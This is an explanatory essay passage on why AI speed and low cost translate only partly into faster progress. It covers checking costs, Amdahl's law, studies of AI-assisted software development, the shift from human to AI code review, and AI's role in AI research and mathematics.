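If checking is free, the system in the example costs $100 per success. If an expert charges $100 to check each attempt, the cost per success rises to $600. At $180 per check, it reaches $1,000, the same as hiring the expert to do the task.

Checkers make mistakes too. Suppose a reviewer approves every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones. If the system succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the reviewer approves 20 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so 29% of the approved answers are wrong. If the system succeeds only 2% of the time, 83% of the approved answers are wrong. More attempts don't lower that share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportions. Reliable checking is one reason AI has advanced so far in mathematics, where Lean checks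 proofs with little compute and almost never passes a bad one.

### Steps that cannot go faster

Even a system that never fails can speed up only the parts of a project it does. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. The formula gives these overall speed-ups:

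| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose a vaccine takes 20 months to develop, with ten months spent on design and paperwork and ten on waiting to see which volunteers fall ill. An AI that did the design and paperwork instantly would cut the total to ten months. More speed wouldn't shorten the wait, but a better understanding of immunity might, if it let researchers predict the results and run a shorter trial.

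Amdahl's formula describes how quickly one project finishes. A cheap system can also run more projects at once, so ten vaccines might be ready after ten months instead of one vaccine after 20 months. This works until the projects run out of something else, such as volunteers or money.

Christiano accepted in 2021 that doubling AI labour wouldn't double total output, because of bottlenecks. But he didn't think there were enough bottlenecks to prevent further doublings from having massive effects once AI systems were contributing about as much as people.

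### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied gave its engineers a year to double their output using AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

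Part of that increase would probably have happened without AI. When the researchers compared developers who had started using AI with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Developers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61.

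Anthropic released three stronger models during the study, but developers who used AI did not clearly increase their lead over the others after any of the releases. This could mean that cheap, steady help mattered more than how well a model understood code. But by then few developers worked without AI, so the researchers could have missed a real effect.

AI raised output by about 44% in code begun since 2022, compared with an estimated 12% in older code. One possible explanation is that old programs often contain many decisions that nobody wrote down, and an AI that doesn't know about them may make plausible changes that break something. But the newer code also used more modern technology, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

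Reviewing then became the slow step. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote fewer comments when they reviewed.

So the company partly got around Amdahl's limit by having AI do the checking as well. The share of changes it later had to undo did not rise, which is encouraging, but some faults take years to appear. Human review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI involvement. For the most heavily automated contributors, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

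### From code to finished software

A pull request is only a step towards software that somebody can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. These are the combined effects of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone:

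| What they measured | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The number of lines exaggerates the early gain, since an AI tool may write a hundred lines where a person would write forty. But the gains keep shrinking down the rest of the table. The figure for releases may be slightly low. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, explains that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves.

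Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what AI produced with human effort. They estimate how easily one can replace the other and get an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means not easily at all. If both count equally, a standard formula for a stage with this elasticity is

output = (½ × c⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where c is the amount of code and h is the human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, because the same people still have to test the code, fix it and decide what to release.

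The gains shrink again when software reaches the public. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose from 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time to find and try them. In either case, writing the code was not the main obstacle to people getting more useful software.

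These studies measured tools from early 2026 and earlier. Later systems can do more of the testing and reviewing, which could make human effort easier to replace and preserve more of the gain.

### AI that works on AI

AI research is a favourable setting for weaker AI systems to make up for their limits through speed, low cost and numbers. Much of the work is programming, the companies have the best models and plenty of money, and progress could produce systems with deeper understanding. But according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

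The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives further figures from the company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. But people had to guide the AI repeatedly or contribute themselves in about 88% of changes.

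AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. Suppose writing code takes a quarter of a researcher's week. If AI did all of it instantly, she would work only 1.33 times as fast, by Amdahl's law, because she would still have to decide which experiment to run, wait for chips to become free, and work out why the result was odd.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a significant factor in the lab's stronger position (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*). The company had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks.

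Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, a lab needs more and more help to keep the same pace, and AI may be providing it. The lab may also have sped up after the period that the October report covers. But a lab can release models more often without improving them faster, and Google's parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which would have helped with or without AI's contribution. The October report is better evidence because it compares progress with an earlier trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgement and had a commercial reason to sound impressive.

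In 2022, Christiano expected AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, and to get better at it gradually, with no sudden threshold. That is a good description of a lab where AI writes most of the code while people still direct most of the changes.

### Did large effects come first?

Christiano's claim was about the order of events, so testing it requires a standard for what counts as transforming the world. In the 2021 interview, he described a point at which AI lets people get twice as much done, or do things twice as quickly. AI has probably changed programming more than any other work, but by spring 2026 it had raised software releases by only about 30%, so by this standard it had not yet transformed the world.

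In one field, mathematics, AI surpassed people before it had the broad effects that Christiano expected to see first. It proved the Riemann hypothesis before it had doubled the output of ordinary software companies, let alone hospitals or building firms.

That doesn't refute him, because he was writing about superhuman understanding of "much of the world", and mathematics is a small part of it. The mathematical results also didn't come from depth alone. OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received in October. A human mathematician with that success rate who attempted one problem a year might produce three or four results in a career, but the model could attempt thousands of problems. Speed and numbers can therefore produce superhuman results in a field without each attempt being especially good.

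Still, Christiano expected the large effects to come *well* before superhuman understanding, and this now looks less likely than it did in 2022. AI systems' understanding has deepened quickly in some fields, while companies have been slow to turn cheap AI labour into finished products. If later systems transform medicine or manufacturing, they may by then understand parts of those fields better than anyone does. The large effects could still come before AI surpasses people in most other kinds of knowledge, such as how to run a café.

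### Speed and missing ideas

A person with enough paper and time could carry out any calculation that an AI does, but could do so without understanding it. This weakens the argument that a deeper mind is only a much faster one. A clerk who worked through AlphaZero's calculations by hand would arrive at its strange queen retreat without any idea why the move was good. He would be following a procedure that already contained the understanding, and working faster would not have helped him invent it.

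A better version of the argument is that a fast mind has time to learn. A system that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would do a century of thinking in about five weeks. Mathematicians developed many new concepts during the twentieth century, and such a system might do the same.

The opposing view is that some problems need an idea that a weak mind will never have, however long it thinks. Bostrom describes problems with many interlocking parts and no steps that anyone can check separately. Such problems might require a new way of representing the subject, which many small minds working on separate pieces would not find.

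Readers of *Superintelligence 5* argued about whether the history of science supports this. One had counted important discoveries between 1800 and 2000 and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The number of scientists grew by about as much, so the total hardly changed. He blamed limited attention, because scientists can read only a small part of what others publish.

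Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the early experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires, while later ones required several perfect layers stacked in exactly the right positions. He also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

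If the trouble is limited attention, AI systems would help a great deal, because they could read every paper in a field. If discoveries are getting harder, extra workers would still help, but each one would add less. Neither explanation implies that scientists need an idea they are incapable of having. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stood for 27 years, but people could understand the idea behind its refutation within weeks of seeing it.

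Repeated attempts can help much more if a system learns from its failures. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that it doesn't, so the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Suppose a system starts with a 1% chance of success. Without learning, it has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. If each failure raises its chance on the next attempt by one percentage point, it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

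AlphaZero learned new ideas about chess in this way because every game gave it a clear result. A fast system can get results from a proof checker nearly as quickly as AlphaZero got them from games, so in mathematics speed can lead to deeper understanding. In medicine, it may have to wait ten years to find out whether a treatment prevented a disease, however fast it thinks.
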